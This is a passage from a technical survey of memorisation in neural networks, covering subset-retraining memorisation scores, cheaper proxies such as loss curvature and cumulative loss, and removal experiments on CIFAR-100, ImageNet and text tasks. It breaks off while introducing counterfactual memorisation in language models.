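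The actual errors are at most about half as large. The proof uses half the networks for each probability, but in practice every network can be used for both. Since a right-or-wrong answer has a variance of at most ¼, the standard error with 4,000 networks is at most 0.017. It is smaller for images that the networks nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong.

Larger subsets are closer to the full training set, but fewer networks are then trained without a given image. With 99% subsets, only about 40 of 4,000 networks would be trained without the frog image, and the standard error of its memorisation estimate could reach 0.08.

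The method still takes a lot of computation. At the reported speeds, a CIFAR-100 network took about four hours to train on one graphics processor, so 4,000 networks took about 16,000 processor-hours. The ImageNet networks took around 800,000 processor-hours. To make this feasible, Feldman and Zhang accepted training procedures below the state of the art, with about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 73% on ImageNet.

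### Copies of the same image

The algorithm estimates *subsampled influence*, which is leave-one-out influence averaged over random subsets of the training set. Subsampled influence can differ from leave-one-out influence on the full set, most clearly when the training set contains copies of an image.

Suppose a network can learn a photograph's label only from that photograph or an exact copy, and otherwise always gets it wrong. If the training set contains two copies, both have a leave-one-out score of zero, as with the two tree frog photographs described earlier. When each training run uses a random 70% of the data, the second copy is missing 30% of the time and the network depends on the first, so each copy scores 0.3. With three copies, the other two are both missing only 9% of the time, so each copy scores 0.09.

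Pruthi and colleagues object that leave-one-out influence misses the effect of duplicated examples. Subsampling solves this problem for pairs of copies but not for larger groups. Each of ten copies would score about 0.00002, although together they determine whether the network gets the label right. TracInCP would instead attribute an equal share of the fall in loss to each copy.

In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report the opposite view, that leave-one-out influence suits studying rare data because it ignores duplicates.

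The way copies share credit also connects the method to the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of training image i is the average change in accuracy on z when i joins the training set, taken over all orders of adding the images one at a time. The first of k copies to join gets all the credit, so each copy gets 1/k of it on average.

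| Copies in the training set | Leave-one-out | 70% subsets | 50% subsets | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

Feldman and Zhang say that subsampled influence with half-size subsets is closely related to the Shapley value, which they describe as the average gain from adding an example to a uniformly random subset. That average is actually the Banzhaf value. Nearly all uniformly random subsets contain about half the data, whereas the Shapley value averages over random orders, in which image i is equally likely to join at any point. The two values agree for a pair of copies but not for larger groups.

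The Shapley value always divides the whole effect among the training examples, but it weights every training-set size equally, including tiny sets on which a network behaves nothing like the one we want to explain. Usynin and colleagues also doubt that the fairness principles behind it matter for measuring memorisation.

### Checking against real leave-one-out scores

Smaller training sets tend to raise the scores even when there are no exact copies, because each image has fewer similar images from which a network could learn its label. Networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 reach 72.3% accuracy on test images, compared with about 76% for networks trained on the full set. The average memorisation score equals training accuracy minus accuracy on new images, so subsampling raises it by about 0.04 if both groups of networks fit their training images equally well.

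Feldman and Zhang call their estimates "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences". Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) checked this in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* by removing each of 150 CIFAR-100 images in turn, retraining the network and comparing the results with subset estimates. The correlation was 0.76, and the rank correlation was 0.71.

The true agreement is probably better than this, because both sides of the comparison were noisy. Kozal and colleagues trained only one network for each removed image and one on the full data. Their subset estimates came from 250 networks, each trained on half the data, so the standard error could be as high as 0.13 under the error bound. Their half-size subsets also differed more from the full training set than Feldman and Zhang's did.

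### Thresholds for high-influence pairs

Feldman's theory predicts that individual memorised images help with individual test images. Feldman and Zhang therefore search for *high-influence pairs* of a training image and a test image that meet three conditions:

- The training image has a memorisation score of at least 0.25.
- Its influence on the test image is at least 0.15.
- Both images have the same label.

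The last condition reduces noise, and it matches the theory, which only explains gains within a subpopulation.

The influence threshold has to be high enough to limit *selection bias*, because the largest of many noisy estimates are mostly ones that noise pushed up. Far more pairs lie just below a threshold than just above it, so noise moves more pairs above the threshold than below it.

CIFAR-100 has 18,099 training images with memorisation estimates above 0.25, and pairing each with the 100 test images in its class gives 1.8 million influence estimates. With 2,000 networks, each estimate has a standard error of at most 0.024. Even if every true influence were zero, up to about 40 estimates would exceed 0.10 by chance, but almost certainly none would exceed 0.15.

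Feldman and Zhang chose the influence threshold by experiment. They ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, training 2,000 networks each time. At a threshold of 0.15, the two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other. The lists agreed much less at thresholds around 0.10. Using all 4,000 networks gave slightly fewer pairs, 1,015, which is consistent with less noise pushing fewer pairs above the threshold. The memorisation threshold matters less because each training image has only one memorisation estimate.

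Because of these thresholds, the search can find rare images that have a single duplicate but may miss larger groups of copies. In the simple case above, each of two copies scores 0.3 and passes both thresholds, while each of three copies scores 0.09 and fails both.

### What the score has in common with other measures

Networks usually fit nearly all their training images, so the first probability in the memorisation score is close to 1. The score is then roughly one minus the network's accuracy on the image when it is left out. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently proposed this left-out accuracy as a measure of how regular an image is, and named it the *consistency score*. This approximation fails for an image that the network never fits. Its consistency score is zero, like that of a fully memorised image, but its memorisation score is zero rather than one.

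*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score measures generalisation, since it depends on whether the network can predict an image's label from other images. The paper compares the score with another measure of memorisation, how accurately a network predicts random labels for its training images, and finds no correlation on CIFAR-100.

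The first point is mostly right but is a weak objection. Feldman's theory is about images whose labels the network cannot infer from the rest of the data, and the score identifies those images. The ability to store an arbitrary label is a different property, and a network may have it equally for typical and unusual images. The lack of correlation therefore shows that the two measures use "memorisation" in different senses, not that either is wrong.

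The datamodels in the earlier comparison with TRAK come from a closely related method. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) also trained networks on random subsets, but then fitted a regression to the network's output on each test example:

output after training on subset I ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, over the examples i in I

If the subsets include each image independently, the best-fitting weight wᵢ equals the average output with image i minus the average output without it. This difference is the subsampled influence of image i on the output, which Feldman and Zhang would estimate by subtracting the two averages directly.

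Subtracting averages treats the effects of all other images as noise, while a regression can estimate those effects and remove them. But 4,000 training runs are too few to determine 50,000 weights, so Ilyas and colleagues add a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This works well if each prediction depends mainly on a small number of training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only part of the network saves computation. Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and kept the output of its second-to-last layer as a fixed description of each image. They then trained 4,000 new last layers, each on 70% of these descriptions. This cut each run from about four hours to 20 seconds.

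The shortcut found only 38 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from the full networks. It found 457 pairs with an influence of at least 0.15 when no condition was placed on memorisation, but the two images in most pairs did not look alike.

This happens because the fixed descriptions came from a network that had trained on every image. If that network had already learned to describe an odd-looking bee much like the other bees, a new last layer could label it correctly without training on it, and the image would seem not to need memorising. The test accuracies fit this explanation. The new last layers reached 75.8%, almost the same as the original network, whereas full networks trained on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%.

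Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer. The last layer has more than 200,000 parameters and may still be able to memorise, but little is left for it to memorise after the earlier layers have memorised so much. The experiment does not show which earlier layers are responsible. Usynin and colleagues describe conflicting evidence, with some studies attributing memorisation to the later layers and another to individual neurons spread throughout the network.

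Last-layer TracIn may still detect memorised images, because it takes its gradients from checkpoints of the original run. Before the network has fitted an odd image, its error on that image is large, and the last layer's gradient contains this error whichever layers later correct it. This is how last-layer TracIn could rank most of the planted label errors in CIFAR-10 near the top. Scores from the final checkpoint alone don't capture this early error.

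### Curvature around an image

Other proxies for Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates need only one training run. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) measures the curvature of the loss as the pixels of a training image change. If a network has learned a label from only one image, small changes to that image may be enough to stop the network predicting the label. The loss should change more gradually when many similar images support the label.

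Let H be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the parameters. Garg and colleagues want the size of the curvature regardless of its sign, so they use the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the trace of H². To estimate this without building H, they draw random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Different entries of v are independent and average to zero, so the off-diagonal terms cancel on average, which gives

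trace(H²) = E[vᵀH²v] = E[‖Hv‖²]

The product Hv is approximately the change in the pixel gradient after a small step h in the direction v, divided by h. Since only the relative size of the scores matters, one can drop the division:

curvature score = average of ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖², over random vectors v and training epochs

where ∇ is now the gradient with respect to the pixels x. Each random vector needs one extra gradient at the shifted image.

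The curvature scores from one ResNet-18 had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, and 0.90 for the 5,000 most memorised images. On ImageNet, the similarity was 0.72 overall and 0.87 for the 50,000 most memorised images.

Cosine similarity overstates the agreement because it is high for any two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much. Suppose two images have memorisation scores of 0.9 and 1.0, and a proxy measure gives them 1.0 and 0.9. The proxy reverses their order, but the cosine similarity is still 0.994. The most memorised images all have scores near 1, so cosine similarity is especially uninformative for that group.

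Garg and colleagues also found images that the retraining scores had not flagged. When they trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels, such as the same photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". They suggest that Feldman and Zhang's scores miss these images because training stopped before the networks had memorised everything, and because leaving out part of the data makes the scores of duplicates unreliable.

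Pairs of identical images with different labels can pass the 0.25 memorisation threshold but will tend to rank well below ordinary images with scores near 1. A network predicts the same label for both copies, so after training on both it can be right about only one. In subsets that include a given copy, the other is also present 70% of the time. Averaged over the pair, accuracy on an included copy is therefore at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and the average memorisation score can be no higher.

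*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves that an image's memorisation score is at most a constant plus a multiple of its curvature. Low curvature can therefore rule out strong memorisation if the constants are small, but high curvature alone does not show that an image was memorised.

### Adding up the loss during training

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, use an even simpler stand-in, the *cumulative sample loss*:

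CSL(i) = Σ L(zᵢ, θₜ), over the training steps t

An image's loss drops early and stays low if many other images support its label, but stays high for much longer if the network has to learn the label from that image alone. Summing the image's losses over training also smooths out the fluctuations that occur when the network learns, forgets and relearns an image. Training already computes these losses, so the score needs no extra computation.

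The proof that connects this sum to memorisation goes through the pixel gradient. Suppose the first layer computes Wx from the pixels x, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to the weights is δxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is Wᵀδ. Both contain δ, so

‖Wᵀδ‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖δxᵀ‖

Training that shrinks the weight gradient therefore tends to shrink the pixel gradient as well. Ravikumar and colleagues prove a version of this for minibatches. They then define an image's *learning time* as the first step at which its average squared pixel gradient so far falls below a threshold. Average memorisation is at most a multiple of average learning time plus a constant, and average learning time has a similar bound in terms of cumulative loss. Combining the two gives

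average memorisation ≤ (average CSL + β − ξ) / L

where L is the largest possible loss, ξ is an offset and β is the most that removing one training example can change the loss on any example.

The term β makes this bound uninformative when memorisation is strong. If removing a single outlier raises its loss from zero to the maximum, β is at least L, so the right-hand side is at least 1, the maximum memorisation score. Ravikumar and colleagues can drop β if they make the seemingly reasonable assumption that training on the other images usually lowers the loss on the one left out. Even then, the result is only an upper bound on averages, so it does not guarantee that the images with the highest cumulative loss are the most memorised.

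The experimental evidence is stronger. The table compares several proxies for memorisation with Feldman and Zhang's scores over all training images, using an Inception network for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Forgetting frequency counts how often the network misclassifies an image after classifying it correctly.

| Stand-in | CIFAR-100, cosine | CIFAR-100, correlation | ImageNet, cosine | ImageNet, correlation |
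|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Curvature | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Cumulative loss predicts the memorisation scores best on both datasets. On ImageNet, forgetting frequency has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the scores but almost no correlation with them, which confirms that cosine similarity is a poor guide. Cumulative loss has a correlation of 0.64 on ImageNet, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in the scores. Among the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet images, the correlation falls to 0.21. Correlations usually fall when the scores in a group are similar, but a figure this low suggests that cumulative loss is better at finding the memorised group than at ranking the images within it.

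These methods are almost equally good at finding planted label errors. When Ravikumar and colleagues changed between 1% and 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels, both curvature and cumulative loss ranked a random mislabelled image above a random correctly labelled one about 99% of the time. Yet on CIFAR-100 the correlation with the retraining scores was 0.49 for curvature and 0.79 for cumulative loss. As with TracIn, success at finding errors is little evidence of how well a score measures anything else.

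### How far the stand-ins can replace retraining

Cumulative loss and TracIn self-influence should rank many images similarly, because the loss and the last-layer gradient both grow with the network's error on an image. TracIn self-influence may therefore agree with the retraining scores about as well as cumulative loss does. This is an inference from the formulas, and the rankings could still differ, because squaring the gradient gives more weight to large errors and a few checkpoints may miss the steps at which the network learned an image.

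Cumulative loss also shares TracIn's weakness of giving high scores to images the network never fits. Usynin and colleagues warn more generally that gradient size often correlates with memorisation but does not measure it, and they prefer retraining when there is enough compute.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, raise a different problem, which is that a single loss score can mostly reflect an image's background. They study Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. Networks learn the backgrounds first, so a common land bird photographed against water has a high loss, while an unusual land bird against land may have a low one. They therefore train one network that relies on the background and a second that learns what the first misses, and add up the loss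 separately for each.

The stand-in may not be at fault, however. A network that relies on backgrounds will probably misclassify the photograph of the land bird against water if it trains without it, so the retraining score would be high too. Both scores depend on which examples are hard for a particular network to predict, and these may not be the examples a person would consider rare.

Researchers continue to propose measures that need less computation. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up pixel gradients over training instead of losses, and proves a formal link to memorisation. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, use only a trained network. They add random noise to its hidden layers and record the lowest noise level at which the network gives its original answer no more than half the time. Highly memorised images tend to reach this point at lower noise levels on both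 CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the curvature approach to image generators, which have no labels to predict. It defines memorisation by how much less likely the generator would be to produce a training image if that image had been left out of training.

Most of these comparisons use subset estimates as the standard, so they don't show how well a stand-in matches true leave-one-out scores. Kozal and colleagues tested a stand-in against both. It records the step after which the network always labels an image correctly, and it had a correlation of 0.81 with their subset estimates. But on the 150 images they removed one at a time, this measure and three distance-based ones agreed with the leave-one-out results much less closely than the subset estimates did.

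## What memorisation scores show about rare examples

Feldman and Zhang used their thousands of networks, each trained on a subset of the data, to give every training image in ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and MNIST a memorisation score. About 32% of the ImageNet images (some 410,000) score 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 36% score above 0.25. High scores are much rarer on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

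Feldman and Zhang displayed images with scores near 0, 0.5 and 1 from classes such as "bobsled" and "bee". Many images with scores near 0 are clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. We would expect this mixture if Feldman's argument is right, but we would also expect it from any network that fits nearly all its training labels. Such a network will memorise the hard images whether or not this is useful. Checking whether memorising these images improves accuracy on new ones is more informative.

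### Removing every memorised image

Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images with memorisation scores at or above a threshold, retrained the network and measured its test accuracy. For comparison, they did the same after removing an equal number of images at random. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random 32%.

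Feldman and Zhang suggest that random removal does less damage because most randomly chosen images are easy and contribute nothing on their own. This explanation is incomplete, because easy images must also matter as a group. About a third of the images in the random 32% are memorised, so if easy images contributed nothing and the effects of memorised images simply added up, random removal would lower accuracy by only 0.32 × 3.4, or 1.1 points. The actual drop was more than twice that. One ordinary frog photograph is redundant while similar ones remain, but removing a third of the data leaves some subpopulations with one example or none.

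The 3.4-point drop is also smaller than Feldman's Zipf example would suggest. Suppose ImageNet had as many subpopulations as training images, n, with Zipf frequencies. A subpopulation seen once would then have an expected frequency of about 0.43/n. If 32% of the images were such singletons, and each raised accuracy on its subpopulation by at least 0.3, removing them would lower accuracy by at least 0.32 × 0.43 × 0.3, or 4.1 points. The drop would be considerably larger if most scores in the group were well above 0.3. Real memorised images therefore seem to contribute less to accuracy on average than the singletons in the example. Many may be mislabelled or come from subpopulations too rare to matter. Learning one image may also help less with others of its kind than Feldman's simplest model assumes.

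### Test images that depend on one training image

High-influence pairs are a closer test of Feldman's account. Each consists of a memorised training image and a test image whose classification depends markedly on it. Feldman and Zhang found such pairs in all three datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of test set | Test images paired with only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
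| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Earlier researchers had searched for such pairs on MNIST without success. Feldman and Zhang found 35, which they take as confirmation that direct leave-one-out retraining takes too much computation for this purpose, even on MNIST.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images are paired with only one training image. This matters for the theory because a training image that is the only one of its kind is the hardest to tell apart from an outlier. But the influence threshold of 0.15 somewhat exaggerates the pattern. For example, a test image with one influence of 0.20 and two of 0.14 counts as depending on a single training image, even though the two weaker influences add up to 0.28.

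At most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised CIFAR-100 images, less than 6%, appear in a pair. The rest may still be useful for images outside the test set. If a subpopulation makes up one in 50,000 images, a test set of 10,000 has only about a one in five chance of containing any of its members, so a memorised image from that subpopulation will usually have no test image to help classify.

To check the pairs, Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in them from CIFAR-100, at most 2% of the training set. They then trained 100 networks on the remaining images and 100 on the full set. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

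| CIFAR-100 test images | Full training set | Without the paired training images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |
| The other 9,112 | 76.4% | 76.3% |

The 888 test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, and the remaining 0.16 is within the noise. So the removed images helped almost only with the test images that the influence estimates had identified. Since these were new training runs, selecting the largest of many noisy estimates can't explain the drop. This is the best evidence in the paper for Feldman's theory, because general explanations, such as hard images teaching the network better features, would imply losses across the whole test set.

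### Near duplicates

Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the photographs. When a training image's influence on a test image exceeds 0.4, the two are almost always near duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, or come from a series of photographs taken together. If a photographer takes five pictures of the same bee and four end up in the training set and one in the test set, learning the four helps with the fifth, but it would help much less with bees that someone else photographed.

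Feldman and Zhang call these pairs artefacts of data collection, but point out that more than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4. The images in pairs below 0.4 look very similar, but in most cases do not come from the same series. Feldman and Zhang chose the examples in their figures at evenly spaced positions in the ranking to avoid cherry-picking.

Their figures also limit how much of the CIFAR-100 result near duplicates can explain. Removing the paired training images caused about 238 extra errors on the 888 test images. If the 80% share holds within CIFAR-100, at least 812 of the 1,015 pairs have influences between 0.15 and 0.4. If their influences can be summed, these pairs account for at least 812 × 0.15, or about 122, of the 238 errors, which leaves at most about half the effect for pairs with influences above 0.4.

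This limit is approximate because the 80% figure does not refer to CIFAR-100 alone, and some pairs below 0.4 also come from the same series. Repeating the removal on a test set without near duplicates would be a more direct check, but Feldman and Zhang did not do this. The share of affected test images is smaller on ImageNet (2.92%) than on CIFAR-100 (8.88%). The ImageNet figure may be closer to what one would find on independently collected photographs, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

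### Agreement between networks

We could learn little about the images from memorisation scores if the scores changed with every choice of architecture. Feldman and Zhang therefore repeated their CIFAR-100 estimates with three other convolutional architectures, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet, and compared each with ResNet-50. They also compared two independent sets of ResNet-50 runs to measure how much the scores differ by chance. Each set of estimates used 2,000 trained networks.

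Feldman and Zhang measured the overlap between lists of memorised images, and the difference in scores, at each threshold. Two sets of ResNet-50 runs produced closely matching lists. Even around an influence of 0.1, where the lists of training-test pairs overlapped less, the estimates differed by less than 0.015 on average. The lists of memorised images from different architectures were also very similar, though they differed more when the networks' accuracies were further apart. Feldman and Zhang conclude that the scores may not depend much on the architecture as long as accuracy is similar.

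Larger differences in network size do change the scores. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Michal Lukasik and colleagues (2023) tracked the scores of individual images as the network grew. Most images' scores fell, but others rose throughout, or rose and then fell. A fall in the average is unsurprising if larger networks are more accurate on new images. The smaller networks presumably had not managed to fit the images whose scores rose.

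Lukasik and colleagues also studied *distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. Distillation improved the small network's accuracy on new images and reduced its memorisation, mostly of images whose memorisation scores rise with network size. So a network can memorise less and be more accurate, although the larger network had trained on the same images and its probabilities could pass on some of what it had memorised.

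### Telling rare images from wrong labels

Feldman and Zhang did not count how many of their high-scoring images were rare, ambiguous or mislabelled. An image of an unusual frog, which is worth keeping, and an image of a frog mislabelled "truck" can both score high, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

In *A Tale of Two Long Tails*, Daniel D'souza and colleagues (2021) tried to separate atypical examples from noisy ones. During training, they gave the network additional altered versions of the examples it was uncertain about. The network then learned the atypical examples at a different rate from the noisy ones. A single loss or memorisation score cannot show this difference, because it measures only how hard an example was and not how the additional versions affect learning.

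Li and colleagues describe another proposal, due to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which combines three measurements:

- how much accuracy falls when someone alters the images slightly to fool the network
- how much different models disagree about whether they get an image right
- how much accuracy falls under differentially private training.

Rare but valid examples should show only a small fall when images are altered, and models should disagree little about them. But disagreement is of doubtful use for the most memorised images. If a fraction p of the models trained without an image classify it correctly, the variance of their results is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. This corresponds to a memorisation score of about 0.5. When the score is near 1, p is near zero and the models hardly disagree, whether the image shows a rare frog or is mislabelled.

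Images can also be hard for other reasons, such as a misleading background. Fazla and Hashemi scored bird and background separately and used the scores to select a tenth of the Waterbirds training data. Training on this selection improved a standard network's accuracy on its worst group of images by 11.33%. This suggests it is useful to know why an image is hard as well as how hard it is.

### Memorised examples in text

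Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three text tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They fine-tuned only the last two layers and the output layer of DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. They estimated memorisation with the influence function instead of retraining on random subsets, measuring how reweighting an example changes the model's probability for that example's label.

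People have labelled individual phrases in film reviews as positive or negative, which allows a rough check of whether highly memorised examples are unusual. The table shows the average percentage of positive phrases.

| Reviews | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised tenth | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| All | 23.2% | 86.4% |
| Least memorised tenth | 14.9% | 94.5% |

The most memorised reviews mix praise and criticism. One negative review credits a film with "tremendous promise" before complaining about its clichés. Zheng and Jiang also found that the words contributing most to an example's memorisation score tend to suggest the wrong label. They found the same pattern in the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. In one highly memorised photograph of a cat, the highest-scoring pixels were around its belly, which makes the cat look like a frog.

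Over five training runs, removing the most memorised 30% of the reviews lowered test accuracy by an average of 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference amounts to about 13 of the 1,821 test reviews. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

The results show that memorised text is useful on average, but they don't show that it helps for the reason Feldman gives. Reviews that mix praise and criticism are hard to classify but may be quite common, so they may not belong to rare subpopulations. Some examples from the sentence task fit that description better. One highly memorised example requires the model to know that someone playing a keyboard is playing the piano, and the pair "keyboard" and "piano" occurs only twice in the training data. But Zheng and Jiang did not search for pairs of training and test examples, so their experiments can't show whether each memorised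 example helps the model with test examples of the same kind.

Their evidence that the influence function can replace retraining is also indirect. On CIFAR-10, removing the images that the function ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing random images did. Removing the images ranked highest by Feldman and Zhang's scores had the same effect on other datasets. But two quite different rankings could both produce this result, as long as each puts enough useful images near the top.

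### When removal helps, and what it leaves behind

Removing hard examples does not always lower accuracy. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in images of prostate tissue. They used colour photographs of stained tissue, and infrared images of the same tissue that contain richer chemical information. They ranked the training images by difficulty, using measures such as how late the network learned an image and how often it forgot it. They then removed the hardest 5%, which they expected to include the most memorised images.

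Test accuracy stayed about the same on the stained images but rose by 2.36 points on the infrared ones. Oh and colleagues think the hard infrared images taught the network misleading patterns shared by many images. They don't attribute the infrared result to memorisation, which they found less of there than on the stained images. The evidence is limited because the average infrared accuracy of 76.4% has a margin of error of 5 points, although the change within each train-test split may be less noisy. If their explanation is correct, the result doesn't contradict Feldman's theory, but it shows that ranking examples by difficulty can pick out harmful ones as well as useful ones.

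Removing the memorised examples from a dataset doesn't stop networks from memorising others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed the training examples most exposed to a privacy attack that guesses whether an example was in the training set. After they retrained the network, other examples that had been safe became exposed to the same attack.

Feldman's model suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a training set contains two photographs of tree frogs taken from below, and someone removes the more unusual one. The other is now the only example of its kind, so the network has to memorise it. An image's exposure to this attack is different from its memorisation score, but both depend on what else is in the training set. A score therefore applies only to one particular dataset, and anyone who deletes the highest-scoring images has to recompute the scores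 for the rest.

### Keeping the images but memorising less

Removal experiments test whether a memorised image raises accuracy on new images like it. They can't show that memorising is necessary, because removing an image also removes anything else the network could learn from it. A network trained on the image without fitting its label might still use it to learn what frogs look like in general. The experiments also don't measure how common each subpopulation is or how accurate the best possible algorithm would be, and the theorem's lower bound on error depends on both. To learn more about necessity, researchers have kept the training data and made the network memorise less.

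Zhou and colleagues tested whether their theory about combinations of rare features carries over from linear models to neural networks. Each input consisted of three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to predict the sum of the digits. They added ten handwritten characters from other writing systems, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each exactly once in training. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, a combination the network had never seen. To reduce memorisation, they applied strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

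| How the network handles the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

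The networks that process each image separately did far better when they could memorise. The network that mixes the images from the start also fitted the training data but failed on the new combinations, so memorising helps here only if the network can separate what it has memorised into parts.

Weight decay has many effects on a network, so it may have done harm in ways unrelated to memorisation. Zhou and colleagues did not compute memorisation scores. The ten characters at test time were the same images as in training, so this part of the experiment tests whether a network can reuse a memorised image in a new combination, not whether it can recognise a new image of the same kind. In a related experiment, they made the digit 9 rare in training and tested on new images of 9s. The networks that process each image separately again did well.

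*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a more targeted method, in which every training image gets a fixed random label and an extra layer is trained to predict that label from the network's last hidden layer. The label is unrelated to the image's content, so the extra layer can succeed only if the hidden layer preserves details that identify individual images. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible labels, it predicted about 70% correctly. The experimenters then used a penalty to train the rest of the network to make these predictions fail.

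On ImageNet, the best setting of the penalty lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. Reshuffling the random labels every epoch left the extra layer with nothing to learn, and the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the penalty left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy. The same happened with a different architecture, which suggests that the difference comes from the dataset.

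The average of Feldman's memorisation score equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. This gap widened on CIFAR-100, so the average score must have risen, even though the extra layer could no longer predict the random labels. The network still fitted the true labels but had lost features that helped with new images. The CIFAR-100 result is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a network stops memorising labels.

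On ImageNet the gap narrowed, so the network memorised fewer labels in Feldman's sense. It also became more accurate, so at least some of the memorisation was unnecessary. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, because fitting a label that is probably wrong does not help, and because better predictions on common images can outweigh worse predictions on rare ones.

Further experiments support both possibilities. When the experimenters added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially. With 10% wrong labels, it mainly stopped the network from fitting the wrong labels, while accuracy on the correctly labelled training images stayed high. When they trained on only part of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if that part was large. With less data, more subpopulations have just one or two examples, so on Feldman's account, not memorising them should reduce test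 accuracy more.

Near duplicates also explain part of the penalty's harm on CIFAR-100. The penalty did less harm on ciFAIR-100, an existing version of the dataset that replaces the duplicated test images with new ones.

On ImageNet, applying the penalty to the last layer did not remove memorisation from the whole network, and the random labels became easier to predict from some earlier layers. Applying it to all twelve layers made the random labels hard to predict from every layer, but test accuracy no longer improved. On a text task, sorting questions by topic, applying the penalty to the last layer reduced memorisation throughout the network but did not improve accuracy.

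The next experiment used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. Performance on classes with more images improved in some cases but not in others. This fits the view that rare examples need memorisation most, but the experiment tested rare classes, whereas Feldman's theory is mainly about rare subpopulations within a class, often with a single example.

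The penalty may also be harsher on small classes because the features that mark a small class help identify its individual images. In a class of ten images, any such feature narrows an image down to one of ten, which makes its random label easier to guess. A penalty against identifying individual images will therefore also discourage the network from learning the class. This could explain some of the loss on rare classes, even if a network could learn them without memorising each image.

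## Attribution and memorisation in language models

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has one label, but every token in a passage is a separate prediction, and the loss on a passage x adds them all up:

L(x) = −Σ log p(xₜ given x₁, ..., xₜ₋₁), over the tokens t

A language model may memorise a phone number in the middle of a letter and predict the rest of the letter from general patterns in English. Its training set is far larger than those Feldman and Zhang used. It can hold billions of passages, and the model often sees each of them only once. Repeating their thousands of training runs is infeasible when a single run is already very expensive. Researchers have therefore either applied the subset method to small models or looked for estimates that need only one run.

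### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the subset method to text. They replaced the probability of a correct label with M(x), the share of tokens in passage x that the model guesses correctly when it sees the true tokens before each one. The *counterfactual memorisation* of x is

mem(x) = average M(x) over models trained with x − average M(x) over models trained without x

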